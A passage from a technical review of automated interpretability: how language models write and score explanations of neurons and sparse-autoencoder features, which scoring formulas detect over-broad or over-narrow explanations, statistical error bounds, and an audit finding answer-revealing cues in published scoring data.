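Lee and colleagues changed only the prompt. Their "Summary" prompt shows each excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens with activations in the top 10%, while OpenAI's shows a column of tokens and numbers. The Summary prompt averages 959 tokens, compared with 2,338 for OpenAI's. They also tried three prompts that put square brackets around the active tokens.

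The researchers scored the explanations by simulation, using GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Five of them also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Explainer and prompt | Score, random neurons | Score, neurons that OpenAI had explained fairly well | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI's prompt | 0.096 | 0.242 | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5, Summary | 0.125 | 0.293 | 4.31 |
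| GPT-4, OpenAI's prompt | 0.121 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4, Summary | 0.124 | 0.225 | 4.40 |

The simpler prompt helped GPT-3.5 a lot and GPT-4 hardly at all. On random neurons, GPT-4 scored about 0.12 with all five prompts, and GPT-3.5 reached the same level with a readable prompt. This apparent ceiling may come from the scorer, since the same fairly weak model did all the scoring.

The human ratings support the result for GPT-3.5 and, like the scores, show no significant difference between prompts for GPT-4. They cover only neurons whose OpenAI explanations had scored above 0.35, and the raters judged from the activations shown on OpenAI's website, not from new sentences.

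In the third column, GPT-3.5 with the Summary prompt has an automated score well above GPT-4's, but people rated GPT-4's explanations slightly higher. The GPT-3.5 sample had 20 neurons per layer and the GPT-4 sample had 10, so this isn't a clean comparison. GPT-3.5's wording may also be easier for a GPT-3.5 scorer to use.

### Revising against counterexamples

In 2023, OpenAI tried to give the explainer new evidence, which a more readable prompt doesn't do. It had GPT-4 come up with possible counterexamples to its own explanations, then revise the explanations based on the neuron's activations on them. In its announcement, OpenAI said that this raised the scores but didn't say by how much.

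Revision should help most with explanations that are too broad, such as "the word 'stop'" for OpenAI's "don't stop" neuron. But top-and-random scoring hardly penalises such explanations, so the gain in score may understate how much revision helps.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) changed both how explanations are written and how they are tested. They look for close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Their explanations are structured into components, presumably so that a feature with two meanings can have both listed, and their explainer refines them repeatedly in a branching search. They report that the structured format and the search each improve explanation quality, and that testing on close negatives exposes biases in existing methods.

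An explainer that revises its explanations against near misses will have an advantage on a test made of near misses. This is less of a concern than it would be with random text, because near misses are what an over-broad explanation gets wrong. But if the explainer revises against the same sentences used in the final test, its score will be too high.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) leave the whole investigation to an agent, a language model that decides its own next steps. The agent proposes several explanations for an SAE feature, designs experiments to test them, and uses the results to refine them. The reported accuracy is higher than that of earlier methods, but part of the evaluation uses sentences written from the explanation, which makes it similar to the experiments the agent used for refinement.

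### Keeping the best of many explanations

An explainer can also write many explanations and keep the one that scores best. Transluce did this on a large scale for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, describe. For one neuron in the last layer, GPT-4o mini wrote five descriptions, which included:

- mentions of stability, reliability or the quality of something (score 0.08)
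- tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" (0.28)
- word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" (0.86)

The other two scored 0.04 and 0.01. The same explainer wrote all five, so after a single attempt, this neuron would probably have looked impossible to explain.

Transluce used the best descriptions as training data. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 randomly chosen neurons, for both strongly positive and strongly negative activations, and Transluce fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring one directly. The best of 50 attempts by the fine-tuned model scored about as well as the best of 150 by the original. Transluce then used the fine-tuned model to describe all 458,752 neurons, keeping the best of 25 attempts each time, for about $21,000. Finally, it trained an explainer based on Llama 3.1 8B on the descriptions of 8,000 of these neurons. This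 model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

In most layers, Transluce's most common scores were close to or above 0.5, while OpenAI's had mostly been close to zero. However, besides the explainer, Transluce changed the scorer, the model the neurons came from, and the test texts, using the 20 most activating texts and 5 random ones instead of 5 of each. Choi and colleagues stress the comparisons between methods rather than the absolute scores. In one comparison, explanations scored higher when the active tokens were marked in the text than with OpenAI's column of tokens and numbers, which agrees with what Lee and colleagues found for GPT-3.5.

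### What selection does to a score

Choosing explanations by their score raises the score even if the explanations don't get any better. Suppose 25 explanations of a neuron are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the expected score of the best one is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of 25}] \approx \text{average} + 1.97\,\sigma$$

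With $\sigma$ = 0.05, the winner scores about 0.10 above the average without being more accurate, and this gain would disappear on new texts. When Transluce rescored the descriptions of 100 neurons on new texts, the scores fell by only 0.04 on average, so chance explains just a small part of its results.

Testing descriptions on new texts can't reveal a bias in the scorer, because the bias affects those scores too. Transluce's scorer was another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict activations from descriptions. The training descriptions came from the GPT-4o mini explainer, and for the final version of the scorer, an earlier scorer had picked the best of them. Such a scorer can learn to associate a phrase with a pattern of activations that no human reader would expect from that phrase. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it may then give higher scores to descriptions that people find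 less useful.

They checked for this with a second scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, which they had not fine-tuned. They also had a human expert, one of the researchers, describe 100 neurons. The expert could revise each description to raise its score and wrote about three per neuron, while the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini wrote 25.

| Scorer | Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini | Human expert | Neurons on which the model scored higher |
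|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The model's lead shrinks but doesn't disappear with the independent scorer. This is good evidence that its descriptions don't score well only because of one scorer's quirks. It is weaker evidence that they are better than the expert's, since the model had eight times as many attempts and nobody asked other people which description they preferred.

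Changing the scorer also doesn't change the texts used in the test. If most of them are the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, a description that is too broad can get the best score with any scorer. In Transluce's own tool for exploring Llama, some "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score based on precision.

Two outside groups tested these descriptions with measures that Transluce had not used to select them. The descriptions did slightly better than ordinary ones on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, but Puri and colleagues found that a high simulation score brought little benefit. Selecting descriptions by their simulation score thus seems to have produced a real but small improvement.

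### Several descriptions for each unit

A one-sentence description will be incomplete if a unit responds to several things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes five descriptions per unit. The method collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them by meaning into five groups, and uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe each group from its 20 most activating excerpts. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

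The team tests a description by generating texts from it and measuring how often those texts activate the unit more strongly than ordinary texts do. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 (OpenAI) |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 (Gur-Arieh) |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 (Gur-Arieh) |
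| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 (Gur-Arieh) |

The comparison between 0.85 and 0.64 is unfair to OpenAI, because PRISM had five attempts and the test itself picked the best. In the team's own control experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons. These wrong descriptions averaged 0.52, but the best of five reached 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single real description.

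The fairer comparison is between 0.85 for the right descriptions and 0.65 for the wrong ones. Their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so the method finds something real about these neurons. But if a neuron responded to all five themes, the average score should be close to the best score, and the average is no higher than OpenAI's. So one or two of the five descriptions are usually good, and a reader can't tell which without running the test.

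The method showed no advantage on SAE features. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* takes the low scores as a sign that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than features, the opposite of what EleutherAI found. But the method may be poorly suited to features. It ranks 512-token excerpts by their average activation, so an excerpt where a feature fires strongly on one token can rank below one where it fires weakly throughout. Features are also inactive on most texts, and the printed formula gives no credit for ties, which could explain how an average score can fall to 0.43, below chance.

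As a human check, a co-author labelled the text groups for six units without seeing the model's descriptions, and rated how varied each unit's five groups were. The ratings correlated highly with an automatic measure of how different the five descriptions are. This gives the measure some support, though from only six units, and doesn't test whether the descriptions are accurate.

### Explaining a feature from its direction

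All of these methods depend on finding good example texts. An SAE feature also has a direction in the model's activations, and a language model can try to describe that direction. In *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024), Dmitrii Kharlapenko and three co-authors had a model do this without any training. They asked it a question like "What does X mean?" and replaced its internal representation of X with a scaled copy of the feature's direction. They judged the answers comparable with Neuronpedia's labels, but noted that those labels came from the relatively weak GPT-3.5.

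Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models for the task. They give the model a fixed prompt and add the feature's direction to the activations at several of its tokens, partway through the network:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \hat{v}$$

Here $h_s$ is the model's activation vector at token $s$, $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activation vectors at those tokens. The strength $\alpha$ is normally 0.2. Only the layers after this point are trainable. The model learns to produce the feature's Neuronpedia explanation and is never given any text that activates the feature.

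The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, was trained on up to 48,000 features from one of its early layers. A language model then judged whether Gemma's explanations of 1,000 new, randomly sampled features agreed with Neuronpedia's. It found agreement for 52% of them, up from 1.6% before training. Agreement was lower for smaller models and for models trained on later layers. With 12,000 training examples, the 27B model's agreement fell from 48% at layer 16 to 25% at layer 53.

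These percentages measure how well the model reproduces Neuronpedia's explanations, including their mistakes. Lee and colleagues had the same problem when they compared explanations by GPT-3.5 with OpenAI's published ones. Measuring agreement can also undervalue an explanation that is better than the published one. For example, one feature's strongest activation was always on the word "forever". Neuronpedia's explanation was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the trained model's was "forever". A judge might reasonably call that a disagreement, although the model's answer fits the evidence better.

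Meng and colleagues picked this example, and they say that agreement doesn't establish correctness. They didn't systematically test whether the new explanations predict activations, and they collected no human ratings. The training and test sets contained only features for which another language model had judged the top texts coherent and Neuronpedia's explanation specific and well supported, so the results provide little evidence about features that are hard to explain.

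### Explainer, scorer or unit?

Transluce's comparison with a human expert is the best evidence on why scores are low. The expert could use the score to revise each description, but still averaged only 0.34 with the scorer that Transluce had not fine-tuned. A score of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the activations. The model that wrote descriptions averaged 0.38, which accounts for about 14%. Using the model's descriptions instead of the expert's raised the score by 0.04 to 0.06, while rating the same descriptions with the fine-tuned scorer raised it by more than 0.2.

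Some of that 0.2 may come from patterns that only the fine-tuned scorer can use, but it suggests that scorers often fail to use a correct description. A score of 0.15 or 0.34 therefore does not measure how much of a neuron's behaviour a sentence can capture.

Scores also depended on the neuron. The expert's and the model's descriptions tended to score poorly on the same neurons, with either scorer. In several layers, the scores formed two separate groups, one high and one low, even though the same explainer had described all the neurons. The average score of the best description rose quickly over the first few attempts and then levelled off.

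A neuron with low scores may respond to several things, or to something the scorer can't recognise in text. Some SAE features may also have no meaning, as Liu and Deng suggest. For these, a better explainer could at most list more accurately where the feature is active.

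## Checking the scoring formulas themselves

Comparing explainers by their scores makes sense only if a worse explanation gets a lower score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether this holds for 18 scoring formulas. They started from correct descriptions, damaged them in controlled ways and checked whether each score fell. Five formulas passed, including correlation, but correlation failed when the team computed it as OpenAI had, on a mix of top-activating and random inputs.

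### One form for 19 methods

The team at the University of California, San Diego, began with 19 published studies of image and language models. In some, people rate images, while others use labelled datasets or a language model that predicts activations. Nearly all the methods compare two lists of numbers, and the team wrote them in that form in a framework called NeuronEval. The activation vector $a$ holds the unit's activation on each input. The concept vector $c$ has a 1 for each input that fits the explanation and a 0 for each one that doesn't, or a probability in between.

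The methods differ in the formula, the source of the concept vector, the dataset, and whether an "input" is a whole text, a token, an image or a pixel. OpenAI's method treats each token as an input, uses the scorer's predictions as the concept vector, and uses correlation as the formula. Huang and colleagues used F1 on generated and corpus sentences.

Some formulas need activations that are either on or off. $B(a)$ turns the highest activations into 1 and the rest into 0, with the cut-off at, say, the top 5%. For a concept vector of ones and zeros, $B(a)\cdot c$ is the number of inputs on which the unit fires and the concept is present, and $\|c\|_1$ is the number on which the concept is present. With recall and precision defined as in Huang and colleagues' test,

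$$\text{Recall} = \frac{B(a)\cdot c}{\|B(a)\|_1} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{B(a)\cdot c}{\|c\|_1} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{B(a)\cdot c}{\|B(a)\|_1 + \|c\|_1 - B(a)\cdot c}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that have both the activation and the concept, divided by the number that have at least one of them. It always ranks explanations in the same order as F1, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (IoU + 1).

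Correlation and mean activation difference (MAD) use the activations as they are. Correlation is the formula behind OpenAI's simulation score, with the concept vector in place of the scorer's estimates. The other formula is

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{c\cdot a}{\|c\|_1} - \frac{(1-c)\cdot a}{\|1-c\|_1}$$

MAD is the unit's average activation where the concept is present minus its average where the concept is absent.

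Writing the methods this way shows what some of them leave out. In the most common kind of human study, people see the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron and say whether the explanation fits them. This measures only recall, because nobody looks at the inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron.

### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The dataset's six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog" and all ones for "animal". The first three columns of scores below come from the paper, and the last two follow from the formulas.

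| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined | undefined |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. Correlation and MAD are undefined for "animal" because every image shows an animal, which would be very unlikely in a large dataset.

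MAD also scores "pet" well above "dog" here, but only because the dataset is tiny. The explanation "dog" misses one cat, which is a quarter of the images without a dog. Among thousands of images, a few missed cats would barely change the average.

### Removing and adding labels

The two checks apply the same idea to large datasets without anyone having to think of a narrower or broader word. For each unit, the procedure is:

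1. Take a concept that describes the unit correctly, with a label for every input, and compute the score.
2. For the missing-labels test, change each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with a probability of one half. The result resembles an explanation that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pets neuron.
3. For the extra-labels test, return to the original labels and change randomly chosen zeros to ones until there are about twice as many ones. The result resembles an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal".
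4. Recompute the score each time and check whether it has fallen by more than 0.001, on a scale where the formula's possible values run from 0 to 1.

The pass rate is the share of units whose score falls. A formula passes if its rate is above 90% on both tests, for both real and simulated units.

Many of the errors in earlier sections fit one of these patterns. For example, an explanation that gives only one of a neuron's several meanings is too narrow, and the explanation "stop" is too broad for the "don't stop" neuron.

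### Why rare concepts are a problem

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 10 of 10,000 texts and 0 on the rest, and the original labels match these activations exactly. The missing-labels test leaves about five of the ten positive labels, and the extra-labels test adds about ten false ones. The scores before any rescaling are as follows.

| Formula | Original labels | Half removed | Number doubled |
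|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

AUC, which EleutherAI used for surprisal scoring under the name AUROC, is the share of pairs ordered correctly, with ties counting as half. The ten false labels fall among 9,990 texts that don't activate the unit, so they affect only about one pair in a thousand. AUC therefore hardly changes, even though half of the labels are now wrong. IoU excludes the thousands of texts that have neither the activation nor the label, so texts with false labels make up half of those it counts.

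With yes-or-no labels that match the unit exactly, AUC is the same as balanced accuracy. If the unit fires on a fraction $\gamma$ of the texts, doubling the labels lowers both by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

This loss is 0.056 when the unit fires on a tenth of the texts, but only 0.0005 when it fires on one in a thousand. The loss in IoU is 0.5 in both cases. SAE features are designed to fire rarely, so the weakness matters most for the units researchers now explain most often.

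Top-and-random sampling makes correlation insensitive to false labels because few of the falsely labeled inputs are sampled, as in Huang and colleagues' "year 2000 and 2001" example. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the unit most and 25 at random. The chance that at least one of the random inputs gets a false label is 93% if the concept occurs in a tenth of all inputs, 22% if it occurs in one in a hundred, and 2.5% if it occurs in one in a thousand. In simulations with units that match their concept perfectly, false labels lowered the correlation on the sample in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of trials, respectively, and lowered the correlation on the full dataset in every trial.

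### Which formulas passed

The team ran the checks on real units in eight settings. Six used image models, with photographs of objects (ImageNet), scenes (Places365) and birds (CUB200). The other two used GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL on 204,800 tokens of web text. These two tested the output units that predict the 500 most common tokens, and the correct label for each unit is the token it predicts. The labels came from the datasets.

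The table gives pass rates for 12 of the 18 formulas.

| Formula | Missing labels, average | Extra labels, average | Missing labels, GPT-2 XL | Extra labels, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
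| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 99.6% | 0% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 96.0% | 49.1% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 74.7% | 50.7% |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | 65.1% | 49.9% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 49.5% | 100% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 49.1% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 1.9% | 16.8% |

Only the first five formulas passed. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means, and AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. A rate near 50% often means that the formula is insensitive to the damage. For example, removing labels at random leaves precision the same on average, so the score falls by chance about half the time.

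Anthropic's studies of SAE features used the rank version of OpenAI's top-and-random correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues think the weakness of top-and-random correlation explains the low F1 values that Huang and colleagues found.

The 18 formulas include balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI's detection score usually uses, though the detection score itself isn't in the team's list of studies. After the team added false labels, balanced accuracy fell for 54% of units on average and for 9% in GPT-2 XL. Its failure to fall for the remaining units is the same weakness that lets the explanation "the word 'stop'" score almost perfectly when the non-activating texts are random.

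The clarity and responsiveness scores in *FADE* have the opposite weakness of favouring explanations that are too narrow. Both are rescaled versions of inverse AUC, which treats the concept as the truth and the activation as the prediction. When half the labels were missing, inverse AUC fell for only 53% of units. *FADE* also reports purity, which corresponds to inverse AUPRC. Inverse AUPRC had rates of 99% and 96% on real units and failed only on simulated units that fire about half the time.

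Missing labels are hard to avoid when a language model writes the test sentences. The generated sentences count as having the concept and the ordinary ones as lacking it, although some ordinary sentences will contain it too. It then helps to use a formula in which missing labels don't lower the explanation's score. But such a formula can't detect an explanation that is too narrow, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining it with another measure, as Huang and colleagues did with precision and recall. The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC passed both checks on simulated units at every frequency. On hidden neurons of an image model, its missing-labels rate was 89%, just below the threshold.

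### Finding the right concept among wrong ones

The team also checked whether the formulas give correct explanations higher scores than incorrect ones. In ten settings, they took units with known concepts, scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept, and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest. This measure is 1 for a perfect result and almost 0 for guessing.

Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81. Correlation with top-and-random sampling reached 0.66, and rank correlation with the same sampling only 0.34. These results broadly agree with the label tests, but precision scored 0.80, nearly as high as F1, despite failing one of those tests. This may be partly because most of the candidates were separate categories, such as different kinds of object, so few comparisons were between a concept and a narrower version of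 it.

Whether correlation scores highest also depends on the labels. When a model supplied the labels for one set of ImageNet units, AUPRC scored 0.75 and correlation 0.70.

Cosine similarity has a flaw that neither label test detects. When the team added 1 to every activation of a set of units in the bird model, cosine similarity's result in this comparison fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other formulas' results didn't change. The next layer can cancel such a constant, so adding it shouldn't affect what a unit means. The team therefore recommends correlation instead.

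### How far the checks can be trusted

Mostly the same formulas did well in the label tests when the team removed a quarter or two-thirds of the labels instead of half, or when it raised or lowered the 0.001 threshold by a factor of ten. The team also replaced the random labels with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and describes the results as essentially identical. The same formulas do pass, but some of the rates differ. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of units with real broader categories and for none with random extra labels. It still fails the test, but the random version may exaggerate how insensitive it is to realistic errors.

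The averages hide a poor result for some of the passing formulas. The project page for *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines passing as a rate of at least 90% in each setting. But when labels were missing, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of the scene model's output units, compared with 84% for AUPRC and 99% for correlation. On this evidence, correlation on an unbiased sample is a safer choice than F1 or IoU.

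None of the language-model units were hidden neurons or SAE features, the units that automated explanations usually describe. The team did test hidden neurons in two image models, but nobody knows the correct concepts for those, so they used the category with the highest IoU, which is one of the formulas under test. Their argument about rare concepts is mathematical and doesn't depend on the kind of unit, so the failures should carry over to SAE features, though the ranking of the formulas that passed may not.

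Passing is also only a necessary condition, because the checks cover explanations that are too broad or too narrow, and a formula can have other faults. For example, a correlation over pooled tokens can be high because the scorer distinguishes active texts from inactive ones, even if it can't identify the active tokens within a text.

The framework also covers only what activates a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues say this may be its most significant limitation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the group's later study of human ratings, states that explanations of a unit's effect on the output will need different methods. In tests on SAE features, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that a feature can have a real statistical association with a concept and still fail an intervention test of its supposed role. The feature may not have that role, or the intervention may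 be too weak to detect it.

### When the concept vector is wrong

All of these formulas assume the concept vector is accurate, but a scorer can misapply a correct explanation, and human labels contain errors too. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had nine paid raters label each of 300 images for five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". About 13% of the ratings were wrong.

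A 13% labeling error rate is enough to ruin the score for a rare concept. If 10 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a single rater with that error rate would apply the label "lizard" to about 9 of them and to 1,299 other images. A neuron that detects lizards perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.07 with these labels. A majority vote of three raters with independent errors would still produce about 460 false labels.

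The team addresses this by weighing each rating against how common the concept is. If a concept occurs in 1% of images, one "yes" raises the probability that it is present to about 6%, and three out of three "yes" ratings raise it to about 75%. This method cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy to about a fifth.

Oikarinen and colleagues also found a way to show raters more of the images that probably matter to the score, without the bias of top-and-random sampling. The formula weights each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an image with 100 times the usual chance counts for a hundredth as much. This reduced labelling costs by a factor of about 30 compared with random sampling. Rating every image for one neuron and one explanation would have cost about $600. They say the same correction would let a top-and-random sample pass the extra-labels test. The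 cost comparisons all come from image models.

### Statistical guarantees

Even a good formula with correct labels gives only an estimate when the sample is limited. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large the error can be. They treat explaining a neuron as machine learning in reverse, since it means finding a human concept that matches part of a network rather than training a network to match a concept. The standard bounds on error in machine learning therefore apply to explanations too.

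Let $C$ be a fixed list of candidate concepts and $n$ the number of randomly drawn inputs. If the formula is accuracy, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the estimated score $\hat{s}$ of every candidate is close to its true score $s$:

$$\left|\hat{s}(a,c) - s(a,c)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad \text{for every } c \in C$$

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.023, so the candidate that scores best in the sample is at most 0.046 worse than the truly best one.

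For AUC in the form this paper uses, $n$ shrinks to $\rho(1-\rho)n$, where $\rho$ is the concept's frequency. If the concept occurs in one input in a thousand, the margin in the same example grows to 0.73, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. Getting it back to 0.023 would take about 10 million inputs. For IoU, only inputs that have the activation or the concept count towards $n$. If a feature fires on 0.1% of texts and its explanation is about right, estimating that one explanation's score to within 0.05 would therefore take roughly 740,000 random texts. These bounds are conservative, so fewer texts may often be enough.

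Accuracy has the tightest bound but fails both label tests. The bound limits the error in estimating the score from a sample, but it doesn't show that accuracy is a good measure. It also requires random sampling, which rules out uncorrected top-and-random samples. Finally, it requires a finite list of candidates, while a language model can write any sentence. Someone could still apply the bound to one finished explanation and a fresh random sample.

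Yan and colleagues also ask whether a different sample would have led to a different explanation. Their method draws 100 new samples from the dataset with replacement, repeats the explanation procedure on each, and reports the set of concepts that covers most of the results. On one image model, the most frequent concept appeared in 67% of the runs with one explainer and 79% with another. Sets covering 90% of the runs contained, on average, about three concepts for the first explainer and two for the second.

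The paper proves a lower limit on the probability that such a set contains the right concept, but its main text and appendix give different formulas for it. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and outscores the others by a fixed margin. It also treats the 100 runs as independent, although all of them reuse one dataset. If that dataset is unrepresentative, every run can give the same misleading answer. The method would therefore not have revealed the illusion in BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning changed from one collection of texts to another.

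If 10,000 features are unrelated to a concept, testing each for a link with it at the usual 5% significance level should produce about 500 false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that automated explanation scoring offers no formal protection against this, and uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the share of false discoveries. This helps to decide which features are worth explaining, but a feature that passes can still have the wrong label.

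## Scores that can be had without reading the explanation

Even a sound formula gives a misleading score if the test items contain cues that reveal their answers. In a preprint dated October 2026, Chen looked for such cues in the public data behind several automated scores. Chen wrote simple explanation-free rules, which use neither the explanation nor the words of the text, and ran them on the same items as the language-model scorers. The rules may use only how an item was built: a token's position, which tokens are marked, and which text a token belongs to.

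The audit found three cues that could help a scorer answer correctly without reading the explanation. Neuronpedia's stored texts for GPT-2 small are cropped so that the feature's strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. In fuzzing, where a scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation, the non-activating texts have marks in fixed places, and the number of marks can also reveal which texts are non-activating. OpenAI's files list each neuron's top-activating excerpts before the random ones.

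### One fuzzing item

Suppose the explanation is "verbs of returning", and the scorer sees this text, with bold for the marks:

"After the long strike ended, the workers **returned to** the factory and began to repair it"

Counting the comma, the text has 17 tokens, the usual length of Neuronpedia's stored texts for GPT-2 small. "Returned" is the ninth, exactly in the middle. A non-activating text might look like this:

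"The museum **opens** at ten **and** closes at six on weekdays**,** but admission **is** always free"

A scorer is supposed to compare the marked words with the explanation. The rule "yes if the ninth token is marked" gets both items right without making that comparison, because the ninth token here is "six", which is not marked.

A stored run typically has 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones. If the ninth token has a mark in 19 of the 20 and in none of the five, the rule's balanced accuracy is

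$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{19}{20} + \frac{5}{5}\right) = 0.975$$

A language model that accepts 15 of the 20 and rejects all five gets 0.875.

Chen applied the rule to 1,001 stored runs, covering 500 randomly chosen features of one GPT-2 small SAE. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the scorer in 500 of the runs, Llama 3.1 70B in another 500, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one.

| Scorer or rule | Balanced accuracy |
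|---|---|
| Yes if the centre token is marked | 0.979 |
| Yes if the number of marks differs from that on non-activating texts | 0.969 |
| Centre rule, if marks on non-activating texts fall at random | 0.880 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.812 |
| All stored scorers together | 0.838 |

The first row depends on marks that Chen reconstructed, because Neuronpedia keeps the texts, the activations and the scorer's answers, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the code of Neuronpedia's scoring program, a modified copy of delphi's predecessor. That code restarts the random-number generator from the same seed each time it marks a non-activating text, so the marks land in the same positions on every such text for a feature. Chen had to infer which version of the code had produced the runs, and the reconstructed positions would be wrong if that inference were wrong.

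The third row gives the result without this assumption. Non-activating texts have 3.6 marks on average, and 3.6 marks placed at random among 17 tokens fall on the middle token about 21% of the time, so the rule wrongly accepts about a fifth of these texts. The rule's average is still above the scorers' 0.838, but it beats them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

The number of marks is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on the seed. Activating texts have 1.9 marks on average, and non-activating texts have 3.6. The difference comes from an inconsistency in the code. On an activating text, the program marks only tokens with at least 30% of that text's peak activation. On a non-activating text, the number of tokens it marks is the average number of all active tokens, including weak ones, rounded up. Readers of Neuronpedia would not expect this, because the site's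 page for the score, which it calls *eleuther_fuzz*, describes the random marks as covering the same proportion of tokens as in activating texts.

### Other pipelines have other cues

Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token texts in which the peak can fall anywhere. The centre rule scores only 0.552 on them, close to chance. The number of marks still helps distinguish the texts, with an average of 19.9 on non-activating texts and 9.2 on activating ones. The count rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. That comparison covers 27 runs for 12 features.

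Delphi doesn't centre its texts by default (turning on the misleadingly named "center examples" setting turns centring off). Without centring, delphi always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating text, but only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there, so the rule "yes unless the 25th token is marked" scores 0.978. Centring the texts removes this cue but leaves a worse one, a fixed mark on the last token, and a rule based on that mark scores 0.994. Chen chose this second rule after seeing the data. The delphi items were built specially for the audit and no language model scored them, so it is unknown how far below these scores a real scorer would fall.

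SAEBench also centres its texts, but this does not cause the same problem. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the judge sees 21-token windows without any highlighting, so a rule based on highlighting cannot be applied.

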